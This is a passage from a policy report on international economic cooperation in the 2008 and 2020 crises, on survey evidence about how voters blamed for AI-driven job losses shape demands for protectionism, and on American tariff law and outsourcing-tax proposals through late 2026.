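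- $500 billion was for the IMF to lend, which would triple its resources to $750 billion. Members would provide $250 billion at once through direct loans, and later fold these into a larger standing arrangement.
- $250 billion took the form of special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the IMF issues and that members can exchange for dollars or other major currencies.
- $100 billion was extra lending by development banks.
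- $250 billion was trade finance, meaning credit that lets an exporter ship goods before the buyer pays.

These sums cost the G20's governments much less than the headline total. The IMF would repay what it borrowed. It allocates special drawing rights according to each member's stake in the fund, so only $100 billion of them went directly to emerging and developing countries. The trade finance figure was a target that relied heavily on private banks and export credit agencies, and governments agreed to put $3–4 billion of their own money into the new pool meant to support it. Even so, the extra lending capacity was valuable to countries without a swap line, which had few other sources of dollars.

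### How well governments kept the trade pledge

In Washington the leaders had also made a standstill pledge not to raise new barriers to trade or investment, restrict exports, or promote exports in ways that broke World Trade Organization (WTO) rules for twelve months. They kept renewing the pledge until 2018. They also said they would try to agree by the end of 2008 on the main terms of the Doha Round, a set of WTO negotiations that had begun in 2001, but they failed to do so.

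The pledge set no penalty for breaking it and did not cover most subsidies to domestic companies. In December 2008, for example, the American government agreed to lend $13.4 billion to two carmakers. Like a tariff, such a loan helps domestic companies compete with foreign rivals, but this one did not clearly break the pledge.

Global Trade Alert, an independent project that monitors trade policy, recorded 172 discriminatory measures by G20 members by the end of September 2009. That was more than one every two days, according to GlobalCapital's *Trade barriers raised despite G20 pledge, report shows*. By the end of August 2013 the total had reached 1,527, according to the economics site VoxEU. The WTO's count, which largely leaves out the subsidies and bailouts that Global Trade Alert includes, was lower. tralac's *WTO report says restrictive trade measures continue to rise in G-20 economies*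 gives 1,244 restrictive measures by 2014, of which governments had removed only 282. The WTO still judged the overall response to the crisis more muted than expected.

Neither count shows how much trade the measures affected, since a duty on one type of nail counts as much as a duty on all cars. Simon Evenett, the economist who leads Global Trade Alert, found no general tariff increases like those of the 1930s (Evenett 2019). But by 2013, 70% of the world's goods exports were competing against some trade distortion introduced since November 2008. Many of these exports were affected because governments helped their own exporters. If China refunds taxes to its steel exporters, for instance, Brazilian steelmakers face a distortion in every country where they compete with Chinese steel. *Mend It, Don't End It* puts the share at over 80% of G20 exports in March 2018, but only 30% if export incentives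 are excluded. These shares are a poor guide to how much trade was lost, because a company can compete against a subsidised rival and still sell abroad.

The pledge itself probably didn't restrain anyone much. VoxEU reports that G20 members did worse than mid-sized trading countries that had made no such promise. That comparison is not quite fair, because large countries have more industries to protect and more money to do it with. The timing of new protectionist measures is better evidence. Evenett (2014) found that they surged in 2008 and 2009, became rarer as the economy recovered in 2010 and 2011, and then increased until 2013 was worse than 2009. The pledge was in force for almost all of this period, so it can't explain the changes, but growth can.

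### The turn to austerity

In April 2010 the IMF advised G20 governments to carry out that year's stimulus in full and begin tightening their budgets in 2011. By that April, Greece could no longer borrow at rates it could afford, and other governments feared the same would happen to them. At the Toronto summit in June, the rich G20 countries promised to halve their budget deficits by 2013.

Stimulus was already fading. Growth depends on how much support changes from one year to the next, so a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% of output was a drag of half a percentage point, even though governments were still spending more than usual. Austerity also reduces output abroad. In the earlier example, a small country that cuts its spending by $1 billion loses $1.7 billion of output, and its trading partners together lose another $1.7 billion. Governments that count only their own losses will therefore cut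 more than they would if they decided together and counted everyone's. The Toronto promise was coordination of a kind, but it encouraged many countries to cut at once. Its supporters could reply that fear of default also spreads across borders, so a country that reassures its lenders helps its neighbours. That argument was strong for Greece but weak for Germany, which could borrow cheaply.

### Did the system work?

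The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The System Worked* (2014) that global economic institutions did what the 2008 crisis required. World trade and output recovered much faster than after 1929, markets stayed mostly open, and the G20 gave emerging economies a larger role. He attributed this partly to American power, which he thought many observers had underestimated, and partly to China's willingness to support the existing order.

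The political scientist Eric Helleiner gave the G20 much less credit in *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014). He thought the Federal Reserve's lending did more to contain the crisis than the G20 or the IMF did, and that governments would have adopted their stimulus programmes without a summit. Evenett's figures suggest that trade policy was worse than Drezner's account implies.

The order of events supports Helleiner's account. All fourteen swap lines were open by 29 October 2008, more than two weeks before the G20's leaders first met, and the joint rate cut came earlier still. China announced its stimulus six days before the Washington summit. The summits produced the standstill pledge, which governments often broke, and the money for the IMF. They may also have persuaded each government that the others would not take advantage of it, but nobody can measure that. Drezner and Helleiner disagree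 less about the outcome than about what counts as "the system". It worked if it includes the Federal Reserve acting on its own judgement, but institutions in which many governments decide together achieved much less.

### Lending and hoarding in 2020

The Federal Reserve reopened some swap lines in May 2010, during Europe's debt crisis. In October 2013 it made the lines with five central banks permanent, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Swap Lines*. When investors rushed for dollars in March 2020, it quickly reopened temporary lines with the nine other partners of 2008. Exante Data's *Fed swap lines during the 2020 global pandemic* shows that borrowing through the lines stood at just under $450 billion in May, roughly four to five times what countries had borrowed from the IMF. By early October it was below $10 billion. The Congressional Research Service notes that the swap lines,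 at their peak, provided more credit than all the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programmes for the American economy combined.

Many governments, however, restricted exports of medical goods in 2020. On 4 March Germany banned exports of masks and other protective equipment, even to other members of the European Union, while Italy was asking for help. By the WTO's count, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports by late April, mostly of protective equipment, medicines and ventilators. WTO rules allow temporary export bans to relieve critical shortages, and the G20 had let its pledge against protectionism lapse.

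Such bans can defeat their own purpose. Suppose one country sews masks and its neighbour makes the filter fabric for both. If the first bans mask exports and the second responds by banning fabric exports, the mask factories stand idle and the fabric piles up. In mid-March the European Union agreed on common controls for exports to the rest of the world, and Germany and France then eased their restrictions on other members. The union could do this because it had a court, a common trade policy and a commission able to put pressure on its members, all of which the G20 lacks.

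Governments also competed for vaccines. Some rich countries ordered enough doses to vaccinate their people several times over. COVAX, the international programme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than 1 billion. It had relied heavily on a manufacturer in India. When infections soared there that spring, the Indian government stopped most vaccine exports until the autumn.

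### Why there was no tariff war

Floating currencies, which countries on the gold standard had lacked, are probably the main reason that governments did not raise tariffs across the board after 2008. Ecuador, which uses the US dollar and cannot devalue, restricted imports of hundreds of products in January 2009. This fits the pattern of the 1930s, when countries that did not devalue tended to restrict trade more, though one small country is weak evidence. Euro members could not devalue against one another either, and they raised no tariffs among themselves, but European law forbids such tariffs, so their case cannot separate the effect of currencies from that of trade rules.

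WTO rules set a ceiling on each country's tariffs, but many developing countries charge much less than their ceiling. A country that charges 10% on shoes and has promised to stay below 35% can more than triple its tariff without breaking any rule. Few of these countries used much of this room, so the rules cannot fully explain their restraint. The rules did influence the form that protection took, as governments relied heavily on subsidies and export incentives, which the WTO controls less tightly than tariffs.

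Supply chains give manufacturers a reason to oppose tariffs. If imported parts make up 60% of the cost of a car, a 10% tariff on parts raises that cost by 6%. Data on individual products could distinguish this explanation from the others. If supply chains restrained governments, governments should have spared parts and taxed finished goods. If trade rules restrained them, tariffs on both should have risen wherever they were below the ceilings set by those rules. If floating currencies were the reason, the pressure for tariffs should have fallen for both.

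Kindleberger's theory of the 1930s would suggest American leadership as the explanation, and 2020 is a useful test. President Trump had raised tariffs on many trading partners and showed little interest in leading a joint response, but the Federal Reserve lent almost as freely as in 2008. So the lending requires a central bank that is free to act and sees a reason to, but it does not seem to require a president who believes in cooperation.

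The Federal Reserve opened swap lines to foreign central banks mainly because the United States shared their exposure. It says that dollar shortages abroad can disrupt American markets. Its choice of partners fits this motive, since the central banks with unlimited access in 2008 were those of the euro area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan, where many of the banks with large dollar debts were based. But most of these countries are also American allies, so the list alone can't show whether exposure or alliance mattered more.

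Floating currencies, trade rules, supply chains and financial ties were all still in place in 2020. General tariff increases were again rare, and many governments lowered tariffs on medical goods, but the same conditions did not prevent the export bans. Whatever discourages governments from blocking imports during a surplus does not stop them from restricting exports during a shortage.

### Cheap liquidity and scarce goods

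One hypothesis that fits both crises is that governments share what they can easily give, above all liquidity, and hoard what they are short of themselves. The Federal Reserve can lend dollars to Japan without leaving Americans with fewer, because it can create more, but a mask sent to Japan is no longer available to an American nurse. Under the gold standard, liquidity was also scarce, because gold lent to Austria left the lender's vault. This may help explain why so few central banks offered enough help in 1931.

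The hypothesis also fits measures between these extremes. Lending to the IMF costs a government little, and the G20 agreed to it within months. Stimulus adds to a country's debt while part of the benefit goes abroad, so governments designed their own programs and many withdrew them early. In August 2021 the IMF issued special drawing rights worth $650 billion, its largest allocation ever, while poor countries were still short of vaccines.

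Low cost may be necessary for governments to share, but it is clearly not sufficient. The Federal Reserve gave swap lines to the same fourteen central banks in 2008 and 2020, and left out India, Indonesia and Turkey both times. Some governments also shared scarce goods. By late March 2021 the European Union had exported 77 million vaccine doses, more than its own residents had received, partly because manufacturers had contracts to fulfil and the union did not want to be known for breaking them.

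How much a country gives up by cooperating may matter less than who decides. Central bankers approved the swap lines without asking a legislature, whereas elected politicians imposed the export bans while voters watched hospitals run out of masks. The IMF funding pledged at the London summit helps separate the two explanations, because it was a loan that cost little but needed politicians' approval. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included an American credit line of up to $100 billion for the IMF by only 226 votes to 202. Congress did not approve a 2010 agreement to increase the IMF's permanent resources until December 2015. Even inexpensive help therefore seems to need either an independent central bank or a long wait for legislators to approve it.

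If the hypothesis holds, the Federal Reserve would probably lend dollars to other central banks again after an investment crash, but governments would be reluctant to share orders for chips. After a displacement shock, jobs and the tax revenue from AI profits would be scarce, and central banks cannot create them.

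## Whom voters blame for lost jobs, and what they ask for

How far mass layoffs lead to protectionism depends partly on whom voters blame. Suppose an insurer in Ohio dismisses 500 claims clerks after buying an AI system that reads claims, moving the difficult cases to a cheaper office in Manila, and hiring engineers from abroad to install the software. Its executives also lost a lot of money on a failed merger. All of these contributed to the layoffs. A clerk who blames the AI may want a tax on automation, and one who blames the executives may want severance pay. A clerk who blames the workers in Manila or the foreign engineers may want protectionist limits on outsourcing or visas.

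Researchers use survey experiments and election results to study how voters react to job losses. In a typical experiment, groups of people read different explanations for the same job losses and then say what the government should do. This measures how an explanation changes stated opinions, but not whether it would change votes. Researchers who study election results have data on real votes, but can't tell from them what voters thought had happened to their jobs.

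### One factory closure, six explanations

Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, analysed the answers of 5,685 Americans who had read a short news article about a garment factory with 900 workers. In the control version, the factory announced its plans for the year. In the other six, it was about to close, each time for a different reason. Respondents then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give financial help to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict clothing imports.

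| Reason for the closure | Restrict imports | Give financial help |
|---|---|---|
| No closure (control) | 10% | 68% |
| Bad management | 12% | 74% |
| New technology | 16% | 72% |
| Falling demand | 17% | 70% |
| Production moving to France | 25% | 64% |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 31% | 61% |
| The same, with a mention of labour abuses | 30% | 61% |

The figures for financial help are approximate because they come from the paper's rounded "persuasion rates", which compare the change in support with the share of people who did not already favour a policy.

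Even after reading about Cambodia, twice as many people chose financial help as import limits. But offshoring increased support only for import limits, while support for financial help fell. Replacing "France" with "Cambodia" raised support for import limits by six percentage points. These results suggest that a government could please most people by helping the unemployed, but that a politician who wants to change minds can do more with a story about foreigners.

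People who read about bad management wanted more help for the workers but hardly any more trade protection. Di Tella and Rodrik think these readers did not want to reward the managers, since a tariff helps a factory's owners as well as its staff. If voters blamed an investment crash on executives who had spent too much on data centres, this result suggests they would prefer unemployment benefits to tariffs. But a crash also reduces demand, and reading about falling demand increased support for import limits.

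The result for technology is harder to interpret. Nobody could choose to restrict the machines, so import limits were the only option that might have kept the factory open. Clothing also faces heavy foreign competition, so a tariff would be a more obvious response to layoffs at a clothing factory than at an insurance office.

The Cambodia story raised support for import limits from 17% to 56% among Trump supporters, and from 7% to 16% among Clinton supporters. People with postgraduate degrees reacted less than half as strongly to offshoring as everyone else. If AI mainly displaced the highly educated, demand for tariffs might therefore grow less than it did after factory closures. But those respondents were reading about garment workers, and might react differently if their own jobs were at stake.

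Blame can also affect what kind of leader people want. In *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025) asked about 3,500 Americans to imagine a local company laying off 1,000 people because it was moving abroad, replacing them with technology or going bankrupt. Respondents were 14 percentage points more likely to say that political leaders should prevent such layoffs when the cause was offshoring rather than bankruptcy, and 9 points more likely when it was automation. Offshoring, but not automation, also made people about 5% more favourable to leaders who ignore rules, see force as sometimes necessary and put local people first even if this upsets the rest of the country. Such a leader would probably be less inclined to honour an international agreement, though the experiment did not test this.

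### What people want when AI takes the jobs

*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, reports a conjoint experiment with 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. Each person judged four of 81 scenarios, either all about AI or all about offshoring. The scenarios' features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each feature mattered. In one scenario, AI halved the price of smartphones and eliminated a quarter of factory jobs but created 25% more jobs in data science. People cared at least as much about prices as about jobs. They also preferred AI to offshoring, especially Democrats.

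The researchers reported the policy results in *The Coming AI Backlash*, an October 2025 article in Foreign Affairs that Vandenbroeck republished. People rated each policy from 1 (strong opposition) to 5 (strong support).

| Policy | Average, all respondents | Average, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | about 4 (first) | roughly 3.5 |
| Regulation | second | not given |
| Social spending | third | well below 3.5 |
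| Immigration limits | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Trade limits | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The article says that people of every party ranked retraining first, but also that immigration limits were the Republicans' most popular policy. These statements cannot both be true, and the figures support the second, so the parties agree less than the article's main message suggests. Even trade limits, the least popular policy, scored above the midpoint of 3. People could also support every policy without considering its cost, whereas a government with little money would have to choose.

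An earlier experiment produced a similar ranking. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) reports a March 2022 survey of 8,033 people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. Everyone read about a manufacturer introducing labour-saving technology. Some learned only about the lost jobs and wages, while others also learned about possible benefits. All groups liked retraining best, and limits on trade and skilled immigration least. Learning about the benefits made people think the company's decision was fairer but did not change which policies they wanted.

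Lower prices had the largest effect on how fair people considered automation. On a five-point scale, they rated its fairness 3.52 on average if it halved the product's price, and 3.19 if the price did not change. So voters might tolerate AI more readily if companies passed on their savings. A tariff would instead raise the price of imported goods, but people may not think of that when they answer a survey question about trade limits.

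What people expect AI to do also predicts which policies they favour. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, sorted 6,056 Americans and Canadians by their beliefs about how AI would affect prices, wages, hiring and workers' skills. They used latent class analysis, a method that looks for groups of people who tend to give the same combination of answers. For example, suppose there are two equally common types. Of the first, 80% expect AI to lower prices and 70% expect it to increase hiring. Of the second, 20% and 10% do. If answers within each type are otherwise unrelated, the chance that someone who expects both effects belongs to the first type is

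$$\frac{0.8\times0.7}{0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.1}\approx 0.97$$

*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) sorts people into four types by what they expect from AI. Complementers expect it to make workers more capable, substituters expect it to replace them, skeptics doubt its promised effects, and uncertains don't know what to expect. The Russell Sage Foundation, which is funding further surveys, says that complementers favour retraining and wage insurance. The paper reports that substituters are more likely to want automation taxes, strict regulation of AI and limits on immigration.

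These beliefs may not cause the policy preferences. Substituters tend to be more conservative, as Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* notes, and many conservatives wanted less immigration long before they had an opinion about AI. This study and the experiment on AI and offshoring used the same survey, so their results are not independent evidence.

### Blaming the wrong cause, or rationing the remaining jobs

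The political scientist Nicole Wu argues that people blame immigrants and foreign workers for job losses that machines caused. In *Misattributed blame?* (Wu, 2021), she finds that American workers whose jobs are easier to automate are more likely to oppose free trade and to want less immigration, even after accounting for other common explanations. Estimates of the causes of past job losses support part of her argument. In one cited by Di Tella and Rodrik, competition from China accounted for about 10% of the manufacturing jobs lost in the United States in the 2000s, or nearly 20% with indirect effects.

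Despite the national averages, someone from a town that used to make furniture may be right to blame imports, because Chinese competition was concentrated in certain industries. Wu's result is also a correlation, so people in jobs that are easy to automate may oppose trade for reasons her data does not capture.

Another possible explanation is that people know AI took the jobs and still want to reserve the remaining ones for their fellow citizens. Suppose 1,000 people, including 100 immigrants, apply for 800 jobs. A citizen's chance of getting one is 80%. If the government excludes the immigrants, it rises to 89%. So a citizen can want fewer immigrants without blaming them for the lost jobs. But if employers respond to the smaller supply of workers by automating another 100 jobs, the citizen's chance falls to 78%, below the original 80%. Magistro and her co-authors warn of this effect in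 their Foreign Affairs article.

Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment gives some evidence for rationing. Participants read that technology was closing the factory, so those who then chose import limits had not mistaken the cause. Substituters also want immigration limits, although they expect AI to replace workers. Misattribution and rationing can both occur, but they call for different responses. Better information might correct a mistake about what caused the layoffs, but it would do less to change the mind of someone who understands the cause and wants to keep foreigners from competing for the remaining jobs.

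A later experiment by Wu found that when Americans learned of a threat from robots, Republicans became more hostile to immigrants and Democrats turned against trade. Almost nobody wanted to slow AI down, according to the Foreign Affairs article. Magistro and Loewen's 2024 paper lists Wu's experiment among several that found little or no average effect on policy preferences but differences between groups. Researchers who compare many groups will find some differences by chance, so other experiments should confirm the party pattern before anyone relies on it.

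Nationalism may also make voters less likely to blame machines. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, propose that people who want their country to be self-sufficient are reluctant to restrict industries in which it leads the world, including high-tech automation. That would help explain why American nationalists might attack outsourcing but defend American AI companies. In a country that buys its AI from abroad, the same theory would predict that nationalists are more willing to restrict it. A German bookkeeper whose employer replaces her with an American AI service could blame both a machine and a foreign company, and a tax on imported AI would satisfy both complaints.

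How easily people can find other work also matters. Bisbee and Rosendorff (2024) measured Americans' insecurity by combining the import competition in their industry with the difficulty of changing occupations. Less secure people expressed more protectionist, xenophobic and isolationist views. AI could make changing occupations harder by automating several similar ones at once. A bookkeeper who might once have become a payroll clerk or an insurance assistant could find those jobs disappearing too.

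### Imports, robots and elections

The China shock was the loss of factory jobs in rich countries as Chinese exports grew rapidly, especially after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. To study its effect on votes, economists usually estimate each region's exposure from the industries it had beforehand:

$$\text{Exposure}_r=\sum_i \frac{L_{ir}}{L_r}\times\frac{\Delta M_i}{L_i}$$

Here $L_{ir}/L_r$ is the share of region $r$'s workers who were in industry $i$, and $\Delta M_i/L_i$ is the national increase in Chinese imports per worker in that industry. If furniture imports rose by $10,000 per furniture worker, a town with 20% of its workers in furniture and none in other affected industries would have an exposure of $2,000, and a town with 2% would have an exposure of $200. Researchers then test whether votes shifted more in the first town. They can study automation the same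 way by replacing imports with newly installed robots.

The main advantage of this method is that a town's voters could hardly have caused the rise in Chinese exports. But furniture towns may differ from others in education, age or religion, and their politics might have changed anyway. Di Tella and Rodrik cite several studies that link the China shock and similar effects of globalisation to the rise of protectionist and nativist movements in the United States and Europe.

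Other researchers have found similar patterns for robots. Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen argued in 2018 that automation contributed to Donald Trump's victory in 2016. In Europe, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig linked automation to support for nationalist and radical-right parties. Baccini and colleagues point out that the effects of automation are difficult to separate from those of trade. Robots displaced the most workers in manufacturing regions, which also faced foreign competition. New technology can also make offshoring easier by reducing the skill a task requires, and many companies choose between robots and foreign workers to cut the same costs.

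Suppose support for nationalists rose by four points in towns with many robots and many imports, and did not change in towns with few of either. Robots, imports or both could have caused the increase. Only towns with many robots but few imports, or the reverse, would help separate the two effects, and there may not be many of them. Even if robots were the cause, the voters might have believed they were voting against imports. A vote for Trump in 2016 was also a vote on immigration, taxes and much else, so it does not show that the voter wanted tariffs.

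Automation also benefits some workers, which can affect how they vote. A study of British workers between 1997 and 2017, described in Magistro and Loewen's 2024 paper, found that new technology benefited people with middling or high levels of education and slightly harmed those with less. Those who benefited became more likely to vote and to support the governing party. In Germany, regions that adopted many robots lost routine jobs but gained service and professional jobs, whose holders tended to support mainstream parties. The researchers judged that this effect outweighed the political damage from the lost jobs.

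This evidence comes mostly from gradual change. A displacement shock would, for a time, leave fewer satisfied workers to offset the angry ones. There might also be fewer winners if AI replaced the professionals who gained from earlier technology.

### Why popular remedies may lose elections

One reason automation might lead people to vote for nationalists, even if they prefer retraining to tariffs, is that they choose between parties rather than separate policies. Suppose a voter rates retraining 4 out of 5 and immigration limits 3.4. If both parties promise retraining but only one promises immigration limits, immigration may decide her vote. The most popular policy may therefore have little influence on the election result.

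Governments can also restrict trade and immigration more quickly than they can retrain or insure workers. Magistro and her co-authors note that deporting people rarely requires a new law, whereas retraining and social insurance usually require legislation and a lot of money. A president can announce how many people the government has deported or how much a tariff has raised long before anyone can tell whether a retraining course has worked. The companies that profit from AI have good reason to promise compensation while they need political support, but less reason to pay it once everyone depends on the technology.

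Some evidence suggests that retraining can still win votes. According to the same article, the political economist Yotam Margalit found that the governing party did better under President George W. Bush in counties where more laid-off workers qualified for retraining. The article also cites research on European democracies finding that people who turn to far-right parties after economic losses tend to stay with them. If that pattern holds, help would have to arrive before voters changed parties.

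Party messages may explain much of the gap between what people say they want and how they vote. Parties have rarely campaigned against technology and have blamed trade and immigration instead, according to work by Wu, the political scientist Diana Mutz and others cited in Magistro and Loewen's paper. Di Tella and Rodrik show that even a short text can have a large effect. Clinton supporters who read about offshoring chose import limits about as often as Trump supporters in the control group. But parties choose messages they expect voters to like, so the messages may partly reflect existing opinions.

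*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) gives parties a reason to avoid talking about AI. The study surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation, and a control group read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but did not significantly increase willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points.

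So voters might agree with a politician who warned about AI without becoming active supporters. The experiment is less informative about protectionism, because none of the nine policies it offered was a tariff or an immigration limit. In a smaller follow-up about two months later, Battiston and colleagues found no remaining effect on policy preferences. But real parties repeat their messages for years, and a familiar leader might be more persuasive than an invented politician.

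Politicians may also hold different beliefs about AI from their voters. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local Canadian politicians with 5,510 of their constituents and finds that the two groups differ systematically in how they expect AI to affect companies, consumers and workers. A politician who expects AI to help workers may be slow to offer protection from it, leaving room for a rival who explains job losses differently.

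### Whether AI will get the blame

Voters may blame AI more readily than they blamed industrial robots, which most of them never saw. Many office workers use AI themselves, and some employers cite it when announcing layoffs. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which workers watched videos of AI doing their most frequent task. The workers became more supportive of automation taxes and AI regulation, but not of ordinary redistribution. People who see a machine doing their own work may therefore be more willing to restrict it than people who read about one in a distant factory.

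*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of U.S. workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. But AI ranked only 29th among the issues most important to Americans in a survey that Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) discussed in May. One possible explanation is that many people are worried but have not yet lost anything.

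Some people may blame AI for job losses that had other causes, as happened with trade. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports that among 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, 3% said they had lost a job because of AI, and 24% knew someone who had been affected. About 75 million Americans are that age, so 3% would be more than 2 million people, about ten times the 208,000 layoffs that Goldman Sachs found companies had attributed to AI. The comparison is rough, since 3% of the sample is only about 32 people and companies do not always give the real reason for layoffs.

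Voters might not blame AI for job losses it caused indirectly. If AI made it easier to move a job from Ohio to Manila, the worker in Ohio would see only that a foreigner had taken her job. If companies waited for a recession before automating, people might blame the recession, the government or imports. Hiring freezes would be even harder to trace to AI, because nobody tells a graduate that software now does the job she would have applied for. She may notice only the people who were hired, some of whom may be foreign.

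## National measures and international institutions at the end of 2026

A government whose voters are losing their jobs can raise a tariff, charge more for visas or block a foreign website within days, without another country's consent. Most of these measures would do little about an AI shock. Emergency dollar lending, IMF loans and common taxes would do more, but they require international agreement. In December 2026 the main central banks could still act together quickly, but G20 governments were struggling to agree on a joint statement.

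### American tariffs and the laws behind them

The American president can impose many tariffs without a vote in Congress. Erica York of the Tax Foundation counted more than 50 changes to the tariff system in President Trump's second term, and estimated that the average American tariff was 12% in late November 2026 (Rainey, *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries*, 2026). That is about half of O'Rourke's average for 32 countries in 1932, though the two figures may be calculated differently.

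Announced tariffs are higher than the ones importers pay. According to Smith's *The gap between statutory and actual tariff rates* (2026), the announced rate averaged 25.7% in December 2025, but Gita Gopinath and Brent Neiman found that the government collected less than half the announced rates that year. A tariff announced during a crisis might therefore restrict trade less than its announced rate suggests.

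Tariffs became harder to impose in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used for his global tariffs did not authorise tariffs. The administration has since replaced most of them with tariffs under other laws. The recent history in this table comes mainly from Almazora (2026), *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*, and the limits come from the laws themselves.

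| Law | What the president needs | Limit | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency | Allows no tariffs | Global tariffs of 2025, now void |
| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | A balance-of-payments problem | 15% for 150 days | 10% global tariff until July 2026 |
| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | An investigation of unfair practices | No fixed rate | 10–12.5% over forced labour since July 2026 |
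| Section 232, Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | An investigation of a threat to national security | No fixed rate | Steel and aluminium |

Section 122 is the quickest of these, but in May the US Court of International Trade ruled 2–1 that Trump had exceeded his authority by using it. Section 301 is slower but safer in court. By July, Froman (2026), in *Trump's New Tariffs*, judged that the rebuilt duties were close to the original ones. But the Tax Policy Center's *Uncertainty Likely To Continue After New Section 301 Tariffs* (2026) estimates that the forced-labour tariffs will raise $581 billion over the budget window, about half of what the void tariffs would have raised.

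On 25 November the US trade representative proposed further duties after an eight-month investigation. USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had "structural excess capacity", meaning that their factories produce more than people want to buy. The duties still need a hearing and public comment, so they could begin in January at the earliest. Imports from China would face a 20% duty on top of existing duties of roughly 25%. For the other 13 economies, which include the European Union, Japan and India, importers would pay the higher of the new duty and the forced-labour tariff, according to IndustryWeek's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026). York expects the new duties to bring the average tariff back towards its previous level of more than 14%.

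South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, which all supply AI hardware, are on the list. If AI investment collapsed in January, their exporters might face new duties just as they lost their American orders. Americans would also pay for the duties. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that American companies and households had borne about 90% of the cost of the 2025 tariffs. The Yale Budget Lab put the yearly cost to a typical household at more than $1,000 (ABC News, *Tariffs will cost US households over $1,000 a year*, August 2026).

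Other countries can also suffer indirectly. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at a G20 finance meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, that American restrictions were pushing some Chinese exports into other markets (Albanian Daily News, *From Atlanta to Miami, the G20 Faces the Economic Cost*, 2026). After a crash, those markets would be shrinking, and their governments might raise tariffs on the diverted goods. Gundermann argues in *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings* (2026) that the proposed duties would make the problem of global excess capacity harder to solve.

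A dispute with Canada shows how fast a trade conflict can still escalate. In the summer of 2026 the United States put a 50% tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, and Canada retaliated. On 8 September Trump signed five more orders, three of which banned certain Canadian imports, according to the *TPC Tariff Tracker* (McClelland and Wong, 2026). The orders' titles refer to "discrimination against the commerce of the United States". That wording matches a section of the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930 that is still in force and allows duties of up to 50%, followed by import bans. Before the November elections the administration eased the tariffs on nine categories of goods.

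### Why a tariff on goods cannot stop software

Customs officers collect a tariff when a physical product enters the country. When an insurer in Ohio replaces its claims clerks with an American AI service, no product enters, because the documents go to a data centre in Virginia and the answers come back from there. If the data centre were in Ireland, the answers would arrive by cable and still not pass through customs.

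A tariff on imported servers could make AI slightly more expensive. Suppose an insurer replaces a clerk who costs $60,000 a year with AI that costs $10,000, a third of it for hardware. If a 20% tariff raised the hardware cost by 20%, the AI would cost about $10,670, and the insurer would still save more than $49,000 a year. The tariff would also raise costs for hospitals and universities that buy servers for other purposes.

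Factory work is a partial exception. If a foreign factory uses robots to make shoes very cheaply, a tariff can keep the shoes out and protect a domestic factory. But the domestic factory can buy the same robots, and a protected market may give it the profits to pay for them. The tariff might therefore save the factory but few of its jobs.

### Taxes on outsourcing and fees for visas

Unlike a tariff, a tax on payments can apply to services. Senator Bernie Moreno introduced the best-known proposal, the *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act* (HIRE Act), in the U.S. Senate in 2025. An American business would pay a 25% tax on any payment to a foreign person for work that benefits consumers in the United States, and could not deduct the payment or the tax from its taxable profit. The revenue would fund retraining, apprenticeships and grants to states.

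Losing the deduction would add almost as much to the cost as the 25% tax. At the American corporate tax rate of 21%, a deductible payment of $100 costs a company $79 after tax. Under the bill, a $100 payment to a call centre in Manila would cost $125, or 58% more. An American supplier would then be cheaper at any price below $158, because $158 × 0.79 is about $125.

Senator Moreno's office, in *New Moreno Bill Would Crack Down on Outsourcing, Fund American Workers* (2025), presented its proposed tax on outsourcing as a way to discourage companies from hiring cheaper workers abroad. The tax might do that and also speed up automation, because an American supplier does not have to employ people. Suppose a call centre in Manila charges $100, an American call centre $200, and an American AI service $120 because people still have to check its answers. The tax would make the AI service cheaper than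 Manila, so the company would switch to the AI and the American call centre would get nothing. As the bill is worded, a payment to an American AI company is not taxable, while a payment to a French one could be.

India and the Philippines would lose the most from the bill. The accounting firm EisnerAmper expects an especially large effect on IT services, call centres, financial services and accounting, which are also types of work that AI does well. Bloomberg Government's *Week in Insights* (2025) calls the bill "functionally a service-sector tariff" and warns that it would raise companies' technology costs. The tax is also meant to pay for retraining, but if it ended outsourcing, it would raise no money for the retraining fund.

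The bill shows how much longer it takes to enact a tax than to issue a tariff order. Its supporters tried and failed to pass it by unanimous consent in the Senate, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments*. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Mass layoffs could give it many more supporters, since both parties have members who dislike outsourcing.

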